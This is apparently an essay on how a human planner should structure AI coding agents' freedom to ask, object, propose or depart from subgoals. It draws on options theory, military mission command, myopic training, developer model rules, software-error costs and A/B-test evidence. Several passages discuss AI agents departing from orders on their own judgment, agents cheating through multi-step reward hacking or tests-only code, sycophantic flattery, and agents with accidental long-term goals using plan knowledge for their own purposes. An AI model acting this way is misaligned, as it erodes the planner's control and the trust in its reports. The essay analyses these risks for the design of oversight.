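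The model is less useful for understanding a planner who has false beliefs. The human in the model knows what she wants and makes only random errors when choosing, whereas the lead's mistaken belief in reminders affects every order. An agent that infers the lead's wishes from her orders would conclude that she values reminders for their own sake, and might send them even if she forgot to ask. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not noisily rational, and mention work by others on people with false beliefs.

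None of the three failures at the clinics was a slip. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies if the agent has better information than the person directing it, since the agent could always choose to obey. But the agent must then judge correctly when its information is better.

### Leaving a subgoal early

A worker may also find, partway through, that a subgoal is no longer worth finishing. Sutton and colleagues studied this for options, their ready-made policies. Suppose a system drops an option whenever it can expect more reward from choosing again by the same plan than from finishing the option and then continuing with the plan. They proved that this system does at least as well from every starting point as one that always finishes its options. It does strictly better from any starting point where there is some chance that it will reach a situation in which dropping the option is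 better.

In one navigation example, a robot crosses an open area in small steps and loses one point per step. It has seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark. The hierarchically optimal route, which is the best one that visits each chosen landmark, takes 600 steps. If the robot may interrupt an option and turn towards the next landmark as soon as that is better, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interruption saves 126 of the 175 extra steps.

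Another of their examples involves something like a needlessly narrow subgoal. An object has to move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, using one option that stops it at 1 and another that stops it at 2. If it has to finish the first option before starting the second, it brakes almost to a standstill halfway and then speeds up again, and the whole journey takes over 200 time steps. If it may switch early, the journey takes 121. The savings vary, though, and in Dietterich's landmark problem they were only about one move per trip.

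The robot still uses only the seven landmarks it was given. An agent with the same freedom could stop improving the page where clinics edit their messages and move on to online cancellation if that was already in the plan, but it would not add the waiting list.

The theorem also relies on the values V and Q, which concern the whole task and which Sutton and colleagues obtain by planning above the level of the individual options. A worker trained only on its own subgoal doesn't have these values. The lead has forecasts for the whole project, so she could make the comparison herself if the worker told her how far it had got and what it had found. The result therefore supports frequent progress reports as well as freedom for the worker.

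### Asking, objecting, proposing and departing

A worker can have several different powers to challenge a subgoal, and a company can grant some of them without the others.

| Power | Example at the clinics | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| To ask | The agent asks what the service should do when a text message fails to arrive | The lead |
| To object | The agent says that patients seem to miss appointments because they can't cancel, then builds the reminders anyway | The lead |
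| To propose a replacement | The agent suggests connecting the waiting list to cancellations and waits for an answer | The lead, though she may approve without judging the proposal |
| To depart from the order | The agent switches on the waiting list and tells her afterwards | The agent, unless she can undo the change |

The robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* can only obey or depart from its orders, so the paper's theorem doesn't show that a worker that can ask also needs the power to depart. Suppose a worker is 80 percent sure that its alternative would save ten hours of work, and thinks it would waste twenty hours if it's wrong. If it departs without asking, it saves 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours on average. If it asks, and the lead can tell whether the alternative would save time, it saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours on average, minus the time spent on the question. Asking is better unless the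 question takes more than four hours.

Asking would also work well for slips. If the lead has twice ordered two reminders and then orders one, the question alone is enough for her to notice her mistake. Asking helps less when the order rests on a false belief, because she may confidently repeat the order. An objection with evidence, such as a list of patients who tried to phone after closing time, is more likely to change her mind.

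Workers that can ask questions, object and make proposals are still limited by the weak form of the ceiling, but they can tell the lead about plans that nobody outside the work would have thought of. A worker that can depart from the lead's plan may exceed that limit, but the lead is then no longer fully the planner.

Questions also take up her time, which counts against the whole arrangement under Gwern's argument about speed. An agent that asks about every failed text message could easily take up more of her time than it saves. It would make sense to let agents depart from their subgoals without asking where mistakes are minor and reversible, such as in the wording of an error message, and require them to ask where patients would notice the difference.

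### How well soldiers guess what their commander wants

Armies have long let subordinates depart from orders. Under *mission command*, which derives from the German army's practice of *Auftragstaktik*, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result he wants, known as the *commander's intent*. The magazine Armchair General describes it as guidance for subordinates who must deviate because their orders no longer fit the situation. Widder (2002) gives the example of the German capture of the Belgian fortress of Eben Emael in May 1940, which tested the initiative of a first lieutenant and a non-commissioned officer.

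A single success doesn't show how often subordinates judge correctly. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes a study that tried to measure this in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order, with a statement of intent, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. Four company commanders under him then wrote their own orders from it.

The company commanders then received two invented situation reports. In one, they could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander had already explained how he expected them to respond, and he then judged their decisions.

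This gave 32 decisions. The battalion commanders said that 17 of them (53 percent) matched their intent. But three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, though he accepted them as broadly consistent with his intent. Without these six, only 11 decisions (34 percent) matched.

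Company commanders whose decisions matched their battalion commander's had referred to his statement of intent and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Some of the others stuck rigidly to their assigned mission even when events elsewhere threatened the larger aim. In some cases the company commander and battalion commander disagreed about what a military term such as "delay" meant. Company commanders who had served longer under the same battalion commander showed no sign of doing better, though their time with him ranged from a week to nearly two years.

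The study was small, and the officers made their decisions on paper. It also measured agreement rather than success, so a decision that the battalion commander rejected might have been better than his own. Still, it suggests that a sentence about the aim may not be enough for a lead to guide her agents. These officers often misunderstood each other, even though people who share training and a profession probably need no more explanation than a language model does.

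But she could copy the exercise by writing down what she would want an agent to do if the text-message provider shut down, or if the reminders were finished in half the time, and then comparing her answers with the agent's. An army can run such an exercise only occasionally, but she could test an agent on hundreds of situations before giving it any freedom.

Coordination is a separate problem. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli commander Moshe Dayan told his units to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours and left almost everything else to them. On one occasion, a brigade stood by while two others fought for an objective. Similarly, if one of the lead's agents changes the format of phone numbers for a good reason, it may break the work of another that relied on the old format. Even a worker with excellent judgment about its own subgoal can cause such a failure if it doesn't tell the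 others what it changed.

### Workers that see only one step

Officers know the larger plan and have reasons to care whether it succeeds. Myopic training removes those reasons for AI workers, and short assignments often keep them from knowing the plan.

An agent rewarded only for finished tests would get no reward for stopping to report the waiting list. Under MONA, the lead could reward the report by approving it. But then the agent learns to raise the objections she will approve, which may not be the right ones.

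She can at least choose how sure the agent should be before it speaks. Suppose she gives one point for an objection she accepts and deducts k points for one she rejects, while silence earns nothing. If p is the probability that she will accept the objection, raising it pays when

p − (1 − p)·k > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 1, the agent should speak when it is more than 50 percent sure. If an accepted objection saves her ten hours and every objection takes an hour to read, she gains nine hours from each accepted objection and loses an hour on each rejected one. She should then set k at 1/9, so that the agent speaks when it is more than 10 percent sure. A company that penalises wrong objections as heavily as it rewards right ones would miss many useful warnings.

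This works best for objections she can check immediately, such as one about the waiting list. An objection to the reminders themselves could take months to confirm, and waiting that long to reward it would make the training less myopic.

Myopic training has the advantage of giving an agent less reason to distort its objections. An agent rewarded over many tasks could object to a difficult subgoal in the hope of getting an easier one next time, but a myopic agent has no stake in its later assignments. In this respect it resembles the unbiased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. It may still exaggerate to win approval for the objection itself.

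The agent also needs to know enough to see that something is wrong. If it has been told only that the booking module needs tests, it has no reason to think that an unused waiting list matters, but it can see why the list matters if it knows that the company wants fewer missed appointments. However, the more the agent knows about the whole plan, the more easily it could plan ahead for purposes of its own.

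MONA's protection comes from what training rewards, so the lead could explain the plan to the agent without restoring the reward for multi-step cheating. But she would lose a second layer of protection, the agent's ignorance of the plan. That matters if the agent acquired long-term goals by accident, which Barak and Edelman think is possible, as does Carlsmith. The agent could also use what it knows about her hopes to make a bad proposal sound attractive.

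A reasonable compromise is to give each agent the final aim and its own subgoal, but not the later steps or the tests that will grade its work. Similarly, under the US Army's 1993 operations manual, a statement of intent should be concise and should not summarise the whole operation. Agents could instead report anything unexpected, such as working code that nothing uses, and let someone else decide whether it matters. This exposes less of the plan but gives the lead more to read.

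### Whether current agents speak up

Developers already train agents to ask questions. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of making an assumption. Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it on complex tasks. These pauses matter because people supervise hard tasks less closely. On Anthropic's public API, some form of human oversight covers 87 percent of actions in simple tasks but only 67 percent in complex ones.

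Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* cites Anthropic's finding that 35 percent of Claude's pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather diagnostic information and 13 percent to clarify a vague request. All three kinds of pause mainly help carry out a task the user has already chosen. An agent could ask many such questions about reminders without suggesting that reminders are the wrong thing to build.

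Anthropic presents the doubling as a sign that its training works, but complex tasks also contain more to ask about, and the comparison doesn't include a model without that training. The figures also don't show how often Claude carried on when it should have asked. A better test would give agents some assignments with known faults and some sound ones, then count how many of the faults they report and how often they object to the sound assignments. Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standard way to compare how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty. Companies run their own tests, and nobody verifies them independently.

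Anthropic also offers a *Plan Mode* in Claude Code, in which Claude proposes a whole plan before doing anything and the user can edit, approve or reject it. The company introduced it partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, but users can also approve a long plan carelessly.

The published rules for these systems mostly allow a worker to challenge an order without overriding it. In the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, an agent asked to fix one bug should point out others it notices but need not fix them. If it disagrees with the user's approach, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. If it can't find a proper way to make some tests pass, it should tell the user instead of writing code that merely satisfies the tests. Under these rules, an agent that came across the waiting list should mention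 it and leave it switched off.

The constitution also lets Claude refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks. A refusal blocks the order without putting Claude's own plan in place, so the planner keeps more control than if Claude departed from the order to follow its own plan.

OpenAI (2025) tells its assistant to think about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's aims, and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example is an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists other OpenAI rules, including that the assistant should highlight possible misalignments and should not be sycophantic. These rules describe intended behaviour, and the models may not always follow them.

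In larger systems, the objection may never reach a person. Anthropic's constitution says that when one copy of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user and treats what they send back as information, not instructions. If an agent three levels down reports the waiting list, another AI system decides whether to tell the lead.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, could undermine all of this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The lead's approval of objections is a similar reward. If she gives lower ratings to agents that question her favourite idea, they will learn to build reminders without comment, and she may take their silence as evidence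 that the plan is sound.

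## How often human plans are wrong and what the errors cost

Advisers, critics and objecting workers are worth having only if planners make serious mistakes fairly often. If the team lead chose the right subgoal 99 times in 100, her judgment would still limit the system, but hardly anyone would notice. Software engineers have argued for decades about how much such mistakes cost, and companies with large websites have more recently been able to count them.

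### Working code that does the wrong thing

A *requirements error* is a mistake in the statement of what software should do. In a coding error, the statement is right but the program doesn't match it. The lead's request for reminders is a requirements error if patients really need a way to cancel, and her agents' tests can't reveal the mistake.

*Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reports that Microsoft's Office Online site lost more than 80 percent of its responses when it replaced a yes-or-no rating with a five-star scale. The new scale presumably worked as designed, and the mistake was in the design. Microsoft took eight months to notice the problem, analyse it and replace the new version.

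### Whether late corrections cost a hundred times more

Many engineers believe requirements errors are the most expensive kind, because so much later work depends on the requirements. If the lead specifies the wrong format for phone numbers, correcting that one sentence a year later could mean changing the database, the reminder service, dozens of tests and the clinics' instructions.

The best-known figures come from *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm. According to *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), Boehm used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The cost of a correction rises about a hundredfold before delivery in his curve for large projects, and less steeply in his curve for small ones.

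Boehm later qualified the claim himself. Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design, and they explained that they had added "often" deliberately. The ratio is closer to five for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture lowers it even in large critical systems, because it confines most corrections to one small module.

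They also estimated that projects spend 40 to 50 percent of their effort on avoidable rework, and named hastily specified requirements as a major source. But they thought some rework was unavoidable, because people often find out what they need only by trying a prototype. If the clinics realise only after seeing the reminder page that they want separate wording for children, the lead has learned something, and it seems harsh to call her original plan an error.

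Requirements errors also occur where people plan very carefully. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, counted the errors found in integration and system testing of two spacecraft that could have had significant or catastrophic effects. There were 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, and they arose most commonly from requirements. Testing caught them before deployment, so the study is better evidence that these errors are common and dangerous than that they are expensive to correct. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that engineers of complicated systems keep discovering requirements during and after deployment, so more planning at the start would not have caught everything.

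Menzies and colleagues doubt the cost curve. They traced nearly every citation of it back to Boehm's book or his related work, and usually found that the original data were no longer available. A 2004 NASA report lists nine sets of figures as studies of the question, but Menzies and colleagues could confirm real project data behind only Boehm's. Four of the others were invented examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

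They then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had kept detailed logs of their time. For each error, the logs showed when it entered the project and when someone removed it. These are the times for errors that entered with the requirements:

| Where developers resolved the error | Median minutes | Minutes at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
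| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The biggest increase from the first row is threefold, and none of the differences between these rows was statistically significant. Across all the errors, only one late correction took significantly longer. Errors from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes to resolve in unit tests, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review.

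Menzies and colleagues divided all the time spent on a phase of checking by the number of errors removed in it. This method should, if anything, have exaggerated the time needed for late corrections, but they still found only small increases. CERM Academy criticises such cost-per-defect figures for ignoring fixed costs. If a final round of tests takes 40 hours however many errors there are, the average is half an hour per error when the tests find 80 and 20 hours when they find two. A team that catches most of its errors early will therefore seem to spend a very long time on each remaining one.

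The projects were mostly small, though, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months, and the data ended at delivery. All 171 projects used a method that includes frequent reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The logs counted something as a defect only if it had to change to make the product correct, so they would not have included reminders that worked perfectly but helped nobody.

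The evidence supports a much narrower claim than the original one. In a small project with frequent reviews, correcting a requirements error late in development seems to cost at most a few times more than correcting it early. The ratio may be far higher in large systems, or once customers depend on the product. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but gave no data that anyone could check.

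### How often tested ideas work

The dispute over correction costs concerns errors that somebody noticed, but an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A website randomly shows some visitors the old version and others a new one. If the two groups' behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the change must be the cause.

Microsoft tested ideas that its teams had thought good enough to build. Kohavi and colleagues report that about a third of them improved the measure they were designed to improve, another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third made things worse.

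Other reported success rates are mostly lower. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that Bing's success rate is below the company's average, and Kohavi, in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, gives 10 to 20 percent. A highly developed product probably has few easy improvements left. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth* lists 10 percent for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and Optimizely reports about 12 percent from its own research. GrowthBook and Optimizely sell testing software, so they benefit if people distrust untested ideas.

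When few ideas work, positive test results are less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas help. Typical tests would detect 80 of them but would also wrongly show an improvement for 2.5 percent of the other 900, or about 22. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would then be false, which matches the figure GrowthBook gives for companies with a 10 percent success rate.

Many failures are too small to notice without a test. A Microsoft marketing team wanted to add three offers to the MSN home page and expected them to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a trial on 5 percent of American visitors, the page's click rate fell by only 0.35 percent. But the lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue, so the company dropped the idea.

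Comparing results before and after a change is a poor substitute for testing both versions at the same time. In one experiment on MSN's property site, the new version increased the click rate by about 2 percent. Comparing the new version in the second week with the old one in the first would have shown an 11 percent increase, because so much else changed between the weeks. The lead would run the same risk if she compared missed appointments in the month before the reminders with those in the month after.

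### What the success rates show about expert judgment

Kohavi and colleagues also asked people to predict results. Before the property site tested six designs for a search box, 21 people guessed which would win. Three were right, about as many as random guessing would produce. In another contest, more than 200 people predicted the outcomes of eight experiments, with three possible answers each. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guesses would have averaged 2.7. But the contest was meant to show people how bad they were at predicting, so the organisers may have chosen experiments with surprising results.

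Experts may still have some skill at choosing subgoals that these tests don't measure. The tested ideas had already passed internal reviews, and judgment may help mostly by removing much worse ideas before anyone builds them. In the earlier model of choosing among proposals, r (the correlation between a planner's ratings and true quality) could be high across all possible plans and still be close to zero among the finalists. GrowthBook attributes Microsoft's relatively high success rate to the work its teams did on ideas before testing them. That suggests careful planning helps, though the companies on its list differ in other ways.

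Companies may also mainly test the ideas they are unsure about, in which case the success rate would understate how good their decisions are overall. Kohavi and colleagues think this bias is smaller than most people assume, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and fewer than half succeeded. They also cite QualPro, a consulting firm that tested 150,000 business ideas over 22 years, mostly away from the web, and reported that 75 percent had no effect or did harm. QualPro sells such tests and so may have an interest in reporting a high failure rate, but its figure suggests that the problem is not limited to websites.

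All these figures leave out ideas that nobody built. At Amazon, an engineer named Greg Linden made a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president thought it would distract people from paying and forbade him to continue. Linden ran an experiment anyway, and the feature proved highly beneficial. It would count as a good idea in a table of success rates, although the person with authority over the plan had rejected it. Nobody knows how many similar ideas were dropped after being rejected. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about wrong subgoals than about missed opportunities.

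An idea can also fail on its target measure but be useful in another way, and clicks are a narrow measure of value. Even so, planner error in these companies is clearly large enough to matter. Suppose a team has nine ideas, of which three gain a point each, three change nothing and three lose a point each. The team would gain nothing by launching all nine, but it would gain three points with the same planners and programmers if it tested them and kept only the successes.

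### Faults in the orders that AI workers receive

Evidence about AI workers is mostly about how well people state a task, and much less about whether it was the right task. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 200 records of work by seven systems in which several language-model agents share a job. The April 2025 version classifies 42 percent of the failures as "specification issues". The final version puts 44 percent in this category, renamed "system design issues".

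Most of the category consists of lapses by the agents, so it is weaker evidence against human planners than it seems. The agents ignored their instructions or assigned roles, repeated steps, lost track of the conversation or didn't stop when they should have. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, lists 11.8 percent for disobeying the task's instructions and, in a different category, 6.8 percent for failing to ask for clarification. The clarification cases are more likely to have started with an unclear order.

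The tasks also came mostly from benchmarks, which fix the goal in advance, so the study could not have shown that people had chosen the wrong goal. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't remove these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation. If so, the people who divided up the work are partly to blame. But the systems they tested used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which developers have since replaced, and newer models may make fewer of the simple mistakes.

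Two audits of coding benchmarks give a better idea of how hard it is to write complete instructions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair jobs from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the existing code, and its repair must pass hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed every job in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 jobs that one of its models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers examined each job, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Even if every other job in the benchmark is sound, about one in six is faulty.

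In 35.5 percent of the 138 jobs, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One job's tests required a function called "get_annotation", though the description never gave that name. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One job's description covered a single bug, for example, but its tests also covered two others.

A worker can fill gaps in a plan only if it already knows what the planner had in mind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized the software's release notes, including a detail that the tests required but the task didn't state.

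OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some task descriptions omit requirements, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, classifies 15 to 24 percent of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

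These percentages don't measure how often the lead's orders are faulty. The benchmarks' builders turned descriptions and tests from old projects into isolated tasks. OpenAI points out that the original developers had often discussed the work at length. The lead can likewise answer a question, or look at a result and say she meant something else. But the audits show how much a written order can leave out, even after three experts have checked it.

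### Whether fast workers make a wrong plan cheaper

If agents can build the reminders in two days instead of twenty, a wrong plan may seem to matter little, since the lead can try it and throw it away. Before coding agents existed, Kohavi and colleagues similarly recommended testing rough prototypes early and finishing only the features that prove useful.

How much she saves depends on how long it takes to find out whether a plan worked. Suppose she tries one plan at a time, each with probability q of success. She needs 1/q attempts on average, so if building takes B days and testing takes T days, she can expect to wait

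(B + T)/q

days for a plan that works. Let q be one third, as at Microsoft. For a large website that can test an idea in ten days, cutting B from twenty days to two reduces the wait from 90 days to 36.

Faster agents help less at the clinics. To detect a fall in missed appointments from 15 to 14 percent at the usual statistical standards, the lead needs nearly 20,000 appointments in each group. Twelve clinics with 200 appointments a week each would take about four months, or roughly 80 working days, to supply both groups. Faster agents would therefore cut her wait only from 300 working days to 246. Raising q from one third to one half would cut it to 200, even with the slow agents. She could run several tests at once, but each would need enough patients of its own or a careful design to separate their effects.

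A planner might skip the tests because building has become so easy. A team that used to launch six untested features a year might launch sixty. At Microsoft's rates, about twenty would help, twenty would do nothing and twenty would do harm, and someone would have to maintain all sixty. The proportions could also get worse, since a team that can build only six features has a reason to drop its weaker ideas.

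Agents can also produce bad work that looks finished. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75 percent of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer with no error message. These are failures of execution, but they make wrong plans harder to diagnose. If appointment reminders don't reduce missed appointments, the lead has to find out whether the reminders were a bad idea or the agents built them badly.

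Speed also matters when later work depends on an early mistake. If the lead takes a month to notice that the phone numbers are in the wrong format, slow programmers might have built one feature that uses them, while fast agents might have built ten. The agents could easily rewrite all ten features, but they would have more trouble undoing the habits of clinic staff or winning back patients who left because they received the wrong messages.

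Making plans cheaper to carry out therefore lowers the cost of a wrong plan when the planner can test it quickly and is willing to abandon it. Otherwise, it is likely to lead to more work on the wrong things. To see which happens more often, a company could randomly assign projects to teams with and without coding agents, have planners record in advance what each subgoal should achieve, and test the results on randomly chosen customers. It would also count all the costs, including maintenance, rework and harm to customers. The total cost per confirmed improvement should fall if agents make mistakes less expensive. If agents mainly add to the wrong work, the teams using them will deliver many more features but few extra improvements.

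Such a study would still miss the good ideas that planners turn down. If building is cheap enough, the company could also test a random sample of the rejected ideas. Comparing their success rate with that of the chosen ideas would show how much the planners' judgment adds, and the successes among them would give the first direct estimate of how much the company loses when planners reject good ideas.

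## Whether people can judge AI proposals and profit from AI advice

People came up with the ideas in the website experiments and then often failed to predict which ones would work. An AI adviser could give the team lead better ideas to choose from, but that helps only if she can tell which are better. Few experiments test this directly. In most experiments, people answer questions with a known answer or say how much they agree with something, and nobody carries out a plan.

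### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

One of the closest tests comes from AI research. In an earlier study, expert reviewers scored research ideas from human experts and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they gave the AI ideas higher scores. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from that study to 43 experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the papers.

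These ideas were plans, since each set out a method and the experiments to test it. The researchers could change details, such as which dataset to use, but not the method. These are the average scores out of ten:

| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

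The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. A laboratory that had funded the highest-rated ideas would probably have picked mostly AI ones and gained nothing by it.

Before seeing results, reviewers often just assumed that a method would succeed, though one admitted that an idea's prospects were "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas included impractical steps. Six proposed having people evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and one called for a dataset that didn't exist. Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the six ideas whose evaluation had changed.

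On average, reviewers overrated the AI ideas. A planner choosing among AI proposals would learn more from r, the correlation between ratings and true quality. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after the work was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.09 for the overall score, compared with 0.02 and 0.16 among the human ideas.

By the earlier formula, a planner who picked the AI idea with the highest predicted effectiveness out of ten would gain 0.26s over a random choice, where s is the standard deviation of the ideas' quality. Picking by the overall score would lose her 0.14s. Both figures are very imprecise, because with 24 ideas a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. The final scores are also noisy, which makes the reviewers' predictions look less accurate than they were. Expert judgment of plans was clearly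 much worse here than people's judgment of a sudoku solution, but we can't conclude that it is worthless.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts an easier task. The experts saw two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from published papers, so the answers were known.

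Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs, five to a pair, and spent about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority was right 48.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The best expert on each topic would have reached 60 percent, but Wen and colleagues chose these experts by their scores on the same pairs, so some were probably just lucky.

On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of shared expertise, because five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time. The experts also tended to be misled when the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one.

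Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a program that looks up related papers. This system was right on 64.4 percent of the experts' pairs and on 77 percent of a full set of 1,585. Without the training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. The system was also right on 63.6 percent of 33 pairs made from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

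These accuracies can be turned into the gain from choosing. If ratings and quality both follow bell curves, someone who picks the better of two random plans with probability a has

r = sin(π(a − ½)).

| Judge | Accuracy | r | Gain from choosing among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 48.9% | −0.03 | −0.05s |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% | 0.31 | 0.48s |
| Trained system, experts' pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.67s |
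| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 | 0.64s |
| Trained system, full set | 77.0% | 0.75 | 1.15s |

In the earlier example, s was four missed appointments a week. A lead who judged plans as well as the best experts and chose among ten would prevent about 1.9 more missed appointments a week than one who picked at random. A lead who judged as well as the trained system did on the same pairs would prevent about 2.7 more, and one who judged no better than the majority would do no better than picking at random.

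The conversion is rough. Wen and colleagues dropped tied pairs, which makes the task easier, but they describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. The system got 29 of them right and the experts' majority got 22, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the ideas had been good enough to appear in a paper, so this test, like the tests of finished designs at Microsoft, provides little evidence about how well experts weed out hopeless ideas. Nine minutes is also much less than the lead would spend on a plan that mattered to her.

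If the result holds up, a machine may judge some plans better than the people who commission them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, for the same kind of prediction on 11,488 pairs. A company could get such a ranking for very little money. But Wen and colleagues describe their system as a black box, so a lead who follows its ranking accepts advice she can't check. She can at least test such a system's track record easily where results arrive within weeks, by comparing hundreds of its past predictions with what happened.

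### Whether people decide better with advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

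People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. If only performance had mattered, it would typically have been better to use just the person or just the AI.

Which one to drop depended on who was stronger. Where people did better alone than the AI did, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people. Where the AI did better alone, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

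| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know when to trust an AI and when to trust themselves. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews were also bad at deciding when to overrule an AI that was better at the task.

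The hotel-review judges did much better than they would have unaided, which counts against the strong form of the ceiling. But they also did four points worse than the AI alone, and planners will be in this position more often as AI systems improve.

But most of these people weren't planning. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks where people chose from fixed options, which is usually closer to answering a question than to choosing a plan. On these tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, they did better by 0.19. This gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Drafting a plan with AI might therefore go better than choosing between finished plans, but few of these experiments measured that.

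Only three of the experiments used the lead's arrangement, in which some parts of the job are assigned to people and others to AI in advance. In those three, the combination came out ahead by 0.22 on average, with a margin of error about three times as large. The pooled results also showed no significant benefit from telling people how confident the AI was or giving them its explanation. This is weak evidence against Leike and colleagues' expectation that explanations would make answers easier to check. All the experiments are older than today's language models, which may explain their answers better.

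### Advice to business owners in Kenya

A field trial in Kenya comes much closer to planning, because participants had to decide what to do with their businesses and then do it. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small firms such as fast-food shops and poultry farms. Half could ask an adviser built on GPT-4 any question through WhatsApp and get three to five practical suggestions in reply. The others received a standard business guide, so that any difference between the groups would not come merely from getting help.

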